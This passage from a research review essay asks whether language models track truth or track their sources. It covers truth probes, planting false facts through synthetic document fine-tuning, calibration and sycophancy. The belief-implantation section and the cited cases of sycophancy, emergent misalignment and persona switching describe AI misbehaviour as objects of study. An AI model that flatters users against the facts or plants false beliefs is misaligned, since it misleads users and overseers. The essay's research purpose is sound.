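The two studies also differ in who makes the statement. Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's turn and read the activations at its end, so the model was processing someone else's claim while playing Darwin. Lampinen and colleagues read the activations at the model's own answer. If a truth direction partly reflects what the current speaker accepts, Lampinen and colleagues' setup should show this more clearly. But Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results didn't change significantly with a scoring method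 that puts the statement in the model's turn.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that the direction a probe learns depends on the layer, the type of task and whether the prompt contains instructions to judge correctness. Two probes that both separate true from false statements in their training data may therefore measure different things during role-play.

Von Klinski and colleagues ran their lie-detector tests on both Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B. Besides the tests with misleading scoring rules and formats, they had the models play 15 characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. A model playing an ancient astronomer, for instance, had to say whether the Earth goes around the Sun each year. Each model answered every question once in character and once as an ordinary assistant.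 The researchers then measured how often a probe ranked a correct answer above a false one. On this measure (AUROC), 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe always ranks the false answer higher.

Most of the earlier probes did well on the answers as the models had given them. But all the false answers followed a description of a character and all the correct ones followed an ordinary assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues therefore also placed both answers after the character's description:

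| What the probe learned from | Llama, original prompts | Llama, both in character | Gemma 3, original prompts | Gemma 3, both in character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True facts under instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.982 | 0.201 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.962 | 0.595 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.885 | 0.934 |
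| Simple facts, some with orders to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 0.945 | 0.900 |

A score of 0.201 means the probe usually ranked the character's false answer above the correct one. It may have been tracking the character's beliefs or only compliance with the prompt. But the new probe, trained on data in which obeying the prompt conflicted with telling the truth, still separated the correct answers from the false ones in the same network.

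Both models therefore seem to keep information about the correct answer while playing a character who would deny it. At least in short exchanges, a network can have one direction that follows the role and another that doesn't. The two studies could disagree because each measured a different mixture of these directions. *Persona Perspectives* (2026) similarly treats a persona as a context that changes how a model's other representations relate to each other.

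The stress test also gives a reason to be careful with the small shifts in Llama, since a probe that works poorly on chat text might miss a change that another would detect. In that test, a probe much like the one Sturgeon and colleagues used, trained on bare statements and read at the last word, scored only 0.628 on the original answers. Reading the activations at the marker that ends the model's turn raised this to 0.900. Sturgeon and colleagues tested their probe on chat-formatted facts, where it scored 0.92 at layer 56, but those facts didn't come from a model playing a role.

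The new probe performed worst on fictional characters. On Gemma 3, its score for the wizard was 0.693 with both answers in character. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the training text describes fictional worlds at length and consistently, so facts about them may become entangled with facts about the real world. That would be a drawback of modeling the world of a text as well as the world outside it.

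Training on wrong answers doesn't guarantee a stable probe, since Lampinen and colleagues used opposite-day answers in much the same way and their scores still inverted. Von Klinski and colleagues studied only single exchanges, so their result may not carry over to longer conversations. A fairer comparison would have a model playing Darwin defend the aether for many turns, then apply both probes to his claims and to ordinary facts. If the new probe still marked the aether as false after the other had inverted, the conversation would have changed the model's representation of the speaker but not of the fact.

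## What does a model learn when its training text is false?

Researchers can train a model on text that makes false claims, such as thousands of documents saying that bakers cook cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. A model that represents only sources should learn that these documents make the claim, while a model that represents the world should either discount the claim or apply it to related questions about ovens, recipes and kitchen safety.

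### Planting a false fact

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic document fine-tuning to plant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, usually one at a time. The researchers started with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the fact is true. A language model then proposed kinds of documents that might mention the fact, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers, and wrote and revised them. The researchers trained Llama on 40,000 of these documents, about 20 million tokens, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

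They compared it with two other methods. In one, they only prompted Llama, using the most convincing of 20 prompts that Claude wrote for each fact. The other, AlphaEdit, directly alters the parameters that link a subject to an attribute.

To measure how deeply a model had taken up a claim, they first checked whether it used the claim in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. They also pressured the model by telling it to distrust what it had just learned, asking it to find the error in a text that repeated the claim, or having another model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they applied truth probes.

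AlphaEdit did badly throughout. Prompting and training on synthetic documents both led the model to use most of the false facts in its work. Under pressure, the prompted model often gave them up, while the model trained on documents mostly kept them and sometimes cited evidence from the invented world to support them. Longer reasoning made little difference. In a similar test, Qwen3-32B changed its position partway through its reasoning at most 10 percent of the time.

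An ordinary truth probe rated most of the planted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did so even for the prompted model, which readily abandoned the claims. A model can therefore abandon a statement that such a probe rates as true, which fits the results on role-play.

Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test on a smaller Llama model. They planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 topics they had left alone. They then looked for a single direction that separated true from false statements on 59 of these topics and still worked on the remaining one. The results depended on how plausible the false fact was:

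| Kind of false fact | Example | Under pressure (large model) | Stricter probe (small model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | Missed all |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly held | Detected |
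| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Gave way for some facts | Detected |

The recent events were an easy case because the original model already found many of the false versions plausible. Detection by the stricter probe also doesn't prove disbelief, since the probe may have picked up on words for surprise, which the synthetic documents used much more often than web pages do.

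A golfer's decision has few consequences, but an inverse cube law of gravity would leave planets without stable orbits, so it conflicts with almost everything written about the solar system. The model trained on this law used it to solve physics problems, and the law even affected the model's estimates of the chance of finding exoplanets. But when the researchers asked the model to criticize a text stating the law, it could identify the law as false.

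This brittleness could come from a conflict with the model's other knowledge or from the many texts that state the real law. The probability that the original model assigned to a false answer predicted fairly well whether training would implant that answer (r² near 0.6), but either cause could affect that probability.

### One record or several?

The simulator view left open whether a network keeps one record of the facts or a separate record for each kind of writer. The synthetic documents test this because a short tag preceded each one but not the ordinary web pages, so the network could have confined the false claim to tagged text. The tag mainly stopped the model from bringing up the subject in unrelated conversations. When someone asked about cakes without the tag, the model still tended to recommend 450°F. The network seems to have tied its choice of subject to the source, but not the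 claim itself.

A pure model of sources could still explain this. The documents imitated textbooks and academic papers, so the network may have learned that informed people recommend 450°F, and that an assistant says what informed people say. Slocum and colleagues also found that a greater variety of documents made the model much more likely to apply a claim to new tasks, but made little difference to its answers to direct questions. We would expect this whether the network was learning what writers in general think or learning about cakes.

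Labeling the documents as false is a better test. Slocum and colleagues began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another version, they listed the false parts. They also tried "this is a fake document from Makebelievistan". The warnings weakened the model's belief in claims that contradicted basic knowledge but had little or no effect on its belief in the others. When asked directly, the model easily identified the documents as untrustworthy.

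A good model of sources would have learned that someone writes false documents about cakes, without changing its own cake recipes. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark that separates misjudging a source's reliability from judging it correctly but failing to use that judgment. Learning false claims despite the warnings looks like the second failure. Predicting the rest of a document may require knowing its content whether or not the author is lying, and the easiest way for training to store that content may be to change a record that the model also uses for its own answers.

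By contrast, Slocum and colleagues also trained the model on conversations in which a system prompt said that a set of facts was false but told the model to pretend they were true. When the prompt was removed, the trained model no longer showed belief in them. Similar instructions at the top of documents prevented belief less reliably. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training changed the role the model was playing and left its usual, truthful character unaffected. A representation of the speaker can apparently protect the model's knowledge of the facts, but a warning in the text doesn't always activate that representation.

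### Learning which sources to trust

A model can also learn to trust a source because of its track record. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases. One training document might define "xyz" as Cleopatra, while another gave "Queen" as the answer to a question about what xyz did. Each definition began with one of two random strings. One string marked definitions that always agreed with the questions and answers, and the other marked definitions that never did.

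The researchers first trained the language model Pythia-2.8B on these documents. They then trained it on definitions of new aliases, without any questions. A third of these definitions began with the reliable string, a third with the unreliable one, and a third with a string new to the model. When tested, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had begun with the reliable string than if they had begun with the unreliable one.

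The second stage did not reward this difference, and the model had learned to predict all three kinds of definition about equally well. The first stage had changed how much the model later learned from each source, an effect Krasheninnikov and colleagues call implicit meta-learning. They suggest the strings may have come to mean something like "the following is true" and "the following is false".

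In another version of the experiment, some definitions carried the wrong string. When these exceptions were rare, the model learned false definitions with the string that usually marked true ones more than it learned true definitions with the string that usually marked false ones. The source's overall reliability affected the model more than the evidence about the individual alias did.

The effect was small, however, and became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. Unexpectedly, when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with the unfamiliar string than on those with the reliable one. They could not explain this, though the model did better with the reliable string when they combined the two stages of training.

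Slocum and colleagues found no comparable effect of credibility. It made no difference whether their documents cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. But they didn't attribute the claims to sources with a record of being wrong. A source's good reputation may also add little when tens of thousands of documents all agree.

Training can make a tag a strong signal that a statement is true. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about many false facts, with each fact stated in a special tag at the top. The researchers wanted the models to treat any new fact in that tag as true. This worked nearly as well as training separately on each fact on some tests and less well on others, but the models' rate of belief kept rising as the researchers added more facts.

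Models also respond to reliability stated in a prompt, but not always sensibly. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models a wrong answer from a source described as right 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time. Its measure of how often the wrong answer persuaded the model was 1.3, 8.8 and 58.6 percent at those three levels for Google's Gemma, and 2.6, 2.1 and 20.3 percent for Claude. GPT-5.4 barely responded to the stated reliability.

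Bayes' rule gives a standard for such cases. Suppose a question has four options, and a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. Its choice of an option should multiply the odds of that option by

3r / (1 − r)

Advice from a source that is right 25 percent of the time should multiply the odds of the option it chose by 1, which changes nothing. At 5 percent reliability the factor is 0.16, and at zero the advice rules the option out. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested Gemma and Qwen on 200 pairs of exam questions and found that both moved substantially toward the source's choice at 25 percent, and even at zero. Both moved further toward it at 1 percent than at 5 percent. In ordinary text, people seldom mention a prediction they consider worthless, so a model of text might be following that pattern instead of the stated number.

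Models seem to learn reputations without explicit labels, at least for news outlets. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that image-and-text models encode the credibility of eight outlets in a way that correlates with ratings by Media Bias/Fact Check, although it also found errors. Those ratings are one organization's contested judgments, so the correlation doesn't show that the models encode how accurate the outlets are.

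### Facts that no document states

The documents that Slocum and colleagues used repeated the planted claim thousands of times. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model can learn a fact that is only implicit in its training documents. The concern was that developers might remove dangerous information from training data but leave enough hints for a model to reconstruct it.

In one experiment, a model trained only on the results of individual coin flips could identify whether the coin was biased. In another, a model trained on pairs (x, f(x)) could define f and compute its inverse. A model also inferred that an unnamed city was Paris and used this to answer further questions. The models did all this without examples in the prompt or written reasoning.

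None of the documents stated any of these answers, so the model must have combined evidence from many of them. This comes close to the test with the hikers, in which nobody knows where the fire is. But the model's conclusions are only as good as the reports. If people post every heads but only half of their tails, a model trained only on those posts could not recover the coin's true bias, because a more biased coin with honest reporters would produce the same text.

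### Models trained on old books

Old books contain errors that their writers sincerely believed, so researchers don't have to invent false text. Asking a modern model to imagine that it is 1900 doesn't reliably remove later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026), so researchers have trained models from scratch on historical text, mostly in English but also in Polish (*Wieszcz-XIX*, 2026) and Classical Chinese (*Lüshi-1840*, 2026).

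One of the largest is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a smaller model, TypewriterLM, on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. Both teams measured how much descriptions of historical events surprised their models:

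surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes

For talkie, surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Luo and colleagues found that surprise rose around each historical model's own cutoff, but not for a modern Llama model. This confirms that the cutoffs mostly kept later text out of the training data. It doesn't show whether the models learned about the world or about the writers, because neither a model of the world in 1913 nor a model of its writers would contain information about the moon landing.

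These two studies tested knowledge of events, not whether such models repeat the scientific errors of their time. According to its description, *GPT-1905*, another historical model, has learned Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron but nothing about special relativity or the photon. Lorentz's theory assumed an aether, so we would expect the model to affirm that the aether exists. A well-informed physicist in 1905 could reasonably have believed this too, so the error would count against the view that the model models the world only if the old texts contained enough evidence to correct it.

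Genetics would be a better test. Gregor Mendel published the results of his pea experiments in 1866, but biologists mostly ignored them until 1900. German text from before 1900 therefore includes the crucial evidence, in Mendel's paper, but very little writing by people who accepted its implications. If a model trained on that text correctly predicted the outcome of a new cross when asked to answer as a typical biologist of the time, it would be doing more than repeating the common view.

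There is only modest evidence that models trained on old text can make later discoveries. Levine and colleagues cite a question from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, about whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity. They tried an easier test, giving models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language. The models solved some new problems, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Given code that shifted each letter five places forward, one model, talkie, changed a plus sign to a minus sign to shift the letters back. That suggests some grasp of inverse operations, which pre-1931 mathematics books explain.

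*GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes a more ambitious attempt, in which a historical model learned to explain why 19th-century physics fails to account for results such as the photoelectric effect. The model scored 0.58 on a physics evaluation. But it was trained with reinforcement learning on such contradictions, so its score isn't evidence of what text prediction alone can achieve. According to the description of a related model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard GPT-1900 base model was also trained on some text from after 1900.

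Leaks like this are hard to prevent. The 13-billion-parameter talkie learned some details of the Second World War, and TypewriterLM learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced the second leak to a series that began before 1913 and whose later volumes passed the date filter. An apparent discovery could therefore come from leaked text. A failure to discover something isn't strong evidence against a world model either, because these models are still weak. On the stricter of two criteria, TypewriterLM correctly recalled only 6.2 percent of the events before its cutoff that Luo and colleagues asked about, and talkie recalled 34.5 percent.

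### What each view predicts

Suppose that one network keeps separate records of what different sources claim, without marking any of them as true, and another keeps a single record of the world but no information about sources. They would lead us to expect different results:

| Result | Records of sources only | Record of the world only |
|---|---|---|
| A planted claim affects code and estimates | Yes, if the documents resemble informed sources | Yes |
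| A model uses a false law of gravity in one task and rejects it in another | Yes | No |
| Training to pretend doesn't implant the claim | Yes | No |
| A claim labeled as false still takes hold | No | Yes |
| A model learns more from a tag with a good record | No | No |
| A model states a coin's bias after reading only single flips | No | Yes |

Explaining the tag experiment requires both kinds of information, since the source's record changed which claims the model later used to answer questions. Explaining pretending and warning labels also seems to require both, with the model adding most of what it reads to a shared record of facts and information about the source only sometimes preventing this. An ideal predictor, like the one in the weather diaries, would always take the source into account. Current networks seem to do this less well when they learn from a document in training than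 when somebody asks them whether to trust it.

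## What does training on human preferences change?

Post-training introduces a new group of people. Some write good answers to sample questions, and others compare a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer.

Training on written examples still uses the cross-entropy loss, so the network still learns to imitate text. But Wagner and Abend point out that the examples include only helpful responses, so their distribution differs from that of ordinary documents. People who write example answers don't reply to a question with more questions, the way a base model might.

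Training on preferences no longer aims to match a body of text. Developers fit a reward model to the raters' choices, which gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). If training only raised this score, the ideal model would give the highest-scoring answer every time, so developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective for each prompt as

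maximize E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · D(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the starting model's distribution over answers, π is the new one, D is the relative entropy between them, and β sets how hard training pushes toward high scores. The solution is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose a model trained on the conspiracy forum answers that birds are robots 90 percent of the time and that they are animals 10 percent of the time. If the reward for "animals" is 3 points higher and β is 2, the new model will answer "animals" 98 percent of the time.

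Real training only approximates this formula, and the formula doesn't determine what changes inside the network. Training could shift the network toward a different kind of speaker or make it rely more on what it has learned about birds.

### One character among many

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues for the first possibility. It claims that a network learns during initial training to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. It also claims that post-training refines the network's model of one persona, the Assistant, and that users mostly interact with this character. The network is still roughly a predictor, but it now predicts what the Assistant would say.

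Marks and colleagues predict how a training example will generalize by asking what sort of character would respond to the prompt that way. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character. For instance, after training on archaic names for birds, a model claimed that the United States has 38 states, as a 19th-century writer might. Emergent misalignment fits this pattern. Training on insecure code can make a model express a wish to harm people, but not if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, since following a request isn't evidence of malice.

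Training a model on statements about a character can also change how the model plays it. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on many statements saying that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model used German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. This would be surprising if post-training only adjusted the answers to particular prompts.

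Their other evidence includes the way assistants describe themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why people crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. The first example is weak because human explanations of biology often use such phrases, and a network could repeat them without modeling any character, though repetition is a less likely explanation for the claim about the blazer.

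Researchers have also found that assistants reuse internal features from their initial training. In GPT-4o, one feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment also responds to quotes from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Another group found that a direction in activation space associated with being an AI assistant also exists in the corresponding base models, where it appears to represent helpful human characters. Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may find reused features more often because they may be easier to interpret than new ones.

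Other behavior fits the theory less well. Assistants that can do advanced math have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and Claude Haiku 4.5 called 3 + 5 = 8 correct, then incorrect, then correct again. People rarely do this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network is trying to simulate a knowledgeable character but lacks the ability, just as a novelist who doesn't know the boiling point of water might have a scientist character state it wrongly. That may be right, but if we can attribute every strange answer to a lack of ability, such answers can't count against the theory.

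In a more difficult test case, a user writes that the model must calculate a dice probability if a coin lands heads, or help poison a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of this test, it consistently favored the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically gave each side about 50 percent. Post-training had apparently distorted the model's prediction of an event, even in text written as the user rather than the Assistant.

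Views differ on how much of a system's behavior the Assistant explains. On the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a monster in H. P. Lovecraft's stories, the network has alien goals, plays the Assistant only because this serves them, and could stop. On the "operating system" view, the network runs a simulation in which only the characters have goals, which resembles janus's comparison of the model to the laws of physics. The coin toss would reflect the network's own preference on the first view, and the Assistant's traits carrying over into text by other speakers on the second.

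An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for choosing between characters. Suppose a model is trained to answer most questions well but deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice, a well-informed character who lies about the Olympics, or it could learn to switch to Bob, who knows of nothing after 2020, when the Olympics come up. In the second case neither character lies, but the system still misleads the user.

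Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is right. They reject the strictest version of their theory, in which post-trained models are still purely predictive, partly because of the coin toss and partly because a few internal features (under 1 percent in one study) appear only after post-training. The theory seemed to them to work no worse during 2025, when developers did much more post-training, but they think this could change.

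### Rewarding the truth

Other philosophers and scientists think that post-training could do more than select a speaker. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some models, particularly those trained on human feedback, have the kind of causal history with the world that gives internal states meaning. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) examines a version of this argument in which what a state represents depends on the function it acquired through selection. The initial training favors states that help predict text. If people then label answers as true and training makes such answers more likely, it may favor some states because they track the facts. (Whether these states would be beliefs is a further question.)

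A state could gain this new function without changing much, so finding the same truth direction before and after post-training wouldn't refute the argument. But we would expect the network's answers to depend more on that direction after post-training.

### What survives inside the network

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. To locate stored facts, they used Marks and Tegmark's method of swapping activations between matching statements, and mapped which swaps moved the answer toward "true". The maps for the base Llama and the final assistant had a correlation of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the assistant, but the reverse often failed. Post-training therefore seems to have kept the old representations and added new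 ones.

The truth direction also changed little. On statements about cities, a probe trained on the base Llama classified the assistant's activations correctly 95.9 percent of the time, compared with 94.7 percent for a probe trained on the assistant. But the direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed considerably. When Du and colleagues added the assistant's own refusal direction to its activations, it refused every harmless request in their test, but it refused only 8 percent when they added the base model's direction instead.

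*The Truth Stays in the Family* (2026) applies the same idea to attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. It scores heads for truthfulness in a base model and reuses the scores in models derived from it, including some that process images.

The truth direction affected Llama's true-or-false answers only slightly more after post-training. Du and colleagues shifted each model's activations along its own truth direction to reverse these answers. On a scale where 1 means a complete reversal, the average effect across six sets of statements was 0.74 in the base model and 0.76 in the assistant. But a prompt that asks whether a statement is true makes even a base model use what it has learned about truth, so we don't know whether the assistant relies more on this direction when it answers ordinary questions.

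The comparison also used similar prompts for both models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that adding an instruction to judge correctness could make the direction for simple facts almost perpendicular to the original in early and middle layers. Nearly all informed people would agree about the statements Du and colleagues used, so the surviving direction could track either truth or informed opinion.

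### Confidence

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that, for example, about 70 percent of the answers it gives a probability of 70 percent are correct. Base models are often well calibrated. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why prediction training should produce calibration. If a model were right only 60 percent of the time when it was 70 percent confident, lowering its probability for those answers would reduce its cross-entropy loss. Training should make this easy improvement, provided the model can estimate in advance which answer it is likely to give.

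To test this on open-ended questions, they sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. Base models were nearly always well calibrated when answering directly, but not when they first wrote out their reasoning on math problems.

This calibration is relative to a body of text. On the forum where nine in ten writers say that birds are robots, a perfectly calibrated predictor would give "robots" a probability of 0.9 and would be wrong about birds every time. Base models do well on exam questions because the answers that usually follow such questions are correct.

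*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open models before and after post-training on multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Average accuracy rose from 68.1 to 71.8 percent, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 6 to 19 percentage points. With the usual chat format, accuracy was 72.9 percent and the gap was 22 points.

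The reward formula shows how a model could become overconfident without losing any knowledge. Suppose that on some type of question, the model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.6, and that answer is right 60 percent of the time. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, this answer's average reward is 0.6 and that of the only alternative is 0.4. With β at 10, training on these averages raises the probability of the most likely answer to 0.92, although it is still right only 60 percent of the time. This can happen even if raters don't prefer confident answers. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) reports that rewards for checked correctness also worsen calibration.

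The effect of training on supervised examples is less clear. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models built from the same Mistral base model. The one trained only on examples was still fairly well calibrated, but the one then trained with direct preference optimization, which uses preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, was not. However, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that training on examples alone already caused overconfidence. This could happen if the examples come from writers who are nearly always right, because the model would imitate their certainty.

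Post-training can also make a model worse at producing random outcomes. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to sample from a stated distribution. In all three model families it tested, the post-trained version did worse than its base model. Post-training for one of these families, Mistral, reportedly used only supervised training. The base models weren't reliable either, but further training on trillions of tokens of ordinary text and code did not make sampling worse. This fits Wagner and Abend's distinction between matching a distribution and giving the single best response.

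A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who gives it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's, then asked the model whether it was correct. The average probability of "true" was 15.8 percentage points higher when the answer was in the assistant's turn. Knowledge of the facts alone would not produce this difference. It could arise if the model represents the Assistant as a knowledgeable character, whose answers are more likely to be right than a stranger's. Trusting the Assistant's answers more was a mistake in this experiment, because the researchers had inserted all the answers, including the wrong ones.

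### When raters prefer agreement

Sycophancy is the tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is false. For example, a model might agree with a user who writes, "I think birds are robots, but I'm really not sure." Shapira and colleagues prove that the ideal form of preference training increases sycophancy exactly when answers that agree with the user have a higher average value of exp(β · r) than answers that correct the user, where r is an answer's reward and β is how strongly training favors high-reward answers.

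Suppose the starting model agrees with the user 20 percent of the time, agreement earns 1 point more than correction, and β is 2. After training, the model will agree 65 percent of the time. If it had started at 0.1 percent, training would raise that to only 0.7 percent. Moderate training pressure therefore does little harm where the model was already very likely to correct the user.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favor agreement by taking factual questions and adding either a wrong suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates made agreement more common on those prompts and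 rarer on the others. These figures describe scores for answers written on instruction, so they don't show how often assistants flatter users in practice.

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts.

Raters' preferences are one likely cause. Shapira and colleagues cite a finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters tend to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may find such answers more supportive, or they may share the user's misconception and believe the false answer.

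A model trained on human preferences seems to learn what a new set of people, its raters, approve of, and to get closer to modeling the world only where those raters know and reward the truth. Neither the reward nor the cross-entropy loss has a term for truth. Facts affect the reward through what raters know and prefer, much as they affect a corpus through what authors know and choose to write. Raters who check their facts are probably better informed than the average writer on the web, so learning to satisfy them can make a model's answers more accurate. But if the raters share a misconception, training will reward it.

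Preference training also creates a new incentive to model the user. Raters can be biased toward answers that agree with them, whichever side of a dispute they take, and a network can exploit that bias only if it infers which side the user is on. It may also represent the fact correctly and still give the answer that pleases the user.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who writes a prompt also rates the answers, because that person's mistakes then affect the rating. Researchers could test the two explanations of the raters' bias separately by giving the same prompts to raters who share the user's misconception and to raters who know better. If only the first group rewards agreement, the reward model is learning the raters' mistakes. If both groups do, it is also learning their reluctance to contradict people, and better-informed raters wouldn't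 solve the problem.

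## Does reinforcement learning with checkable rewards push models toward modeling the world?

Human raters can reward a false answer because they believe it or because it flatters them. A program that checks sums does neither. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), such a program takes the raters' place. It gives an answer y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y) of 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026), in *DÉJÀQ*, give the standard objective, which in the notation used for preference training is

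maximize E[r(x, y)] − λ · D(π ‖ π₀)

where λ does the job of 1/β in the earlier formula and sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model π₀, usually the one training started from.

The reward term pushes the model toward whatever output the program accepts. The penalty pulls it back toward the reference model's outputs, and so toward imitating the people whose text that model was trained on. If the program checks only the final answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof.

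The ideal solution multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/λ). When λ is 0.2, this factor is about 148. A model that solved a problem 1 percent of the time would then solve it 60 percent of the time, but a model that solved it once in a million tries would still fail more than 99.9 percent of the time. An answer that the reference model never gives would still have zero probability.

Dropping the penalty, as some developers do, doesn't remove this limit entirely, because the model learns only from answers it writes. A common method samples several answers to each problem and makes the better ones more likely. If a model gets a problem right one time in 200 and writes eight answers, there is a 96 percent chance that all eight are wrong, in which case it learns nothing from that problem.

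### What the program checks

Whether such a reward pushes a model toward the world depends on what decides whether an answer passes:

| What the program checks | Example | What decides the reward |
|---|---|---|
| A sum or a proof | 1241 × 123 = 152,643 | The rules of arithmetic or logic |
| The running of a program | The code passes ten tests | The rules of the programming language, and the tests |
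| The result of an action | The robot's cup is on the shelf | How objects behave |
| An event that resolves later | Oil costs more on Friday than on Monday | What happens in the market |

A model trained on arithmetic and programming problems can learn things that nobody has written down, since most products of large numbers appear in no book. But these results follow from rules that the training text already contains. Sutton told Patel that reinforcement learning defines the right thing to say as whatever earns the reward, while text prediction doesn't define one. RLVR answers this objection but not his other one, that mathematics is computation whereas the empirical world has to be learned. A model could become excellent at arithmetic through RLVR without learning any empirical facts, such as facts about birds.

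Actions and later events are different because they can correct a mistake that runs through all the text. Take the coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, although 75 percent of the posts about it report heads. Suppose developers have a model forecast each toss with a probability q of heads, and reward it with

1 − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. A forecast of 0.75 earns 0.7375 on average, and a forecast of 0.6 earns 0.76, which is the maximum. The reward pushes the model toward the coin's real bias, which it couldn't have worked out from the posts. (A plain 0-or-1 reward for naming the right side wouldn't do this, since the best response is to say "heads" every time.) Some of the forecasting bots' accuracy may come from rewards of this general kind.

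Somebody still has to record how each toss landed. If the developers take the results from the same posts, the best forecast is 0.75 again.

Code can also supply much more than a pass or a fail. An execution trace is a record of what a program does as it runs, for example the value of every variable after each line. A model trained to predict such traces gets feedback on every intermediate state. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, describes the general principle for any record in which actions alternate with observations. If h is the history so far, the probability of the next action a and the observation o that follows it splits into two factors:

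P(a, o | h) = P(a | h) · P(o | h, a)

The left factor describes whoever is acting, and the right factor describes how the environment responds. Next-token prediction on the full record trains a model on both. In an execution trace, a programmer writes the lines of code and the machine produces the values, so modeling each of them helps predict the trace. Ordinary text rarely separates the actor from the environment this clearly.

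Zhu warns that a model can predict plausible sequences without reliably predicting the effects of unfamiliar actions or long series of actions. Researchers have therefore trained language models further on records of interaction, for instance with websites. Zhu also mentions Reinforcement World Model Learning, which uses reinforcement learning to make the predicted changes in the environment more accurate. This method trains a world model directly, whereas a reward for solving a task encourages one only if the task needs it.

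### New abilities or better selection?

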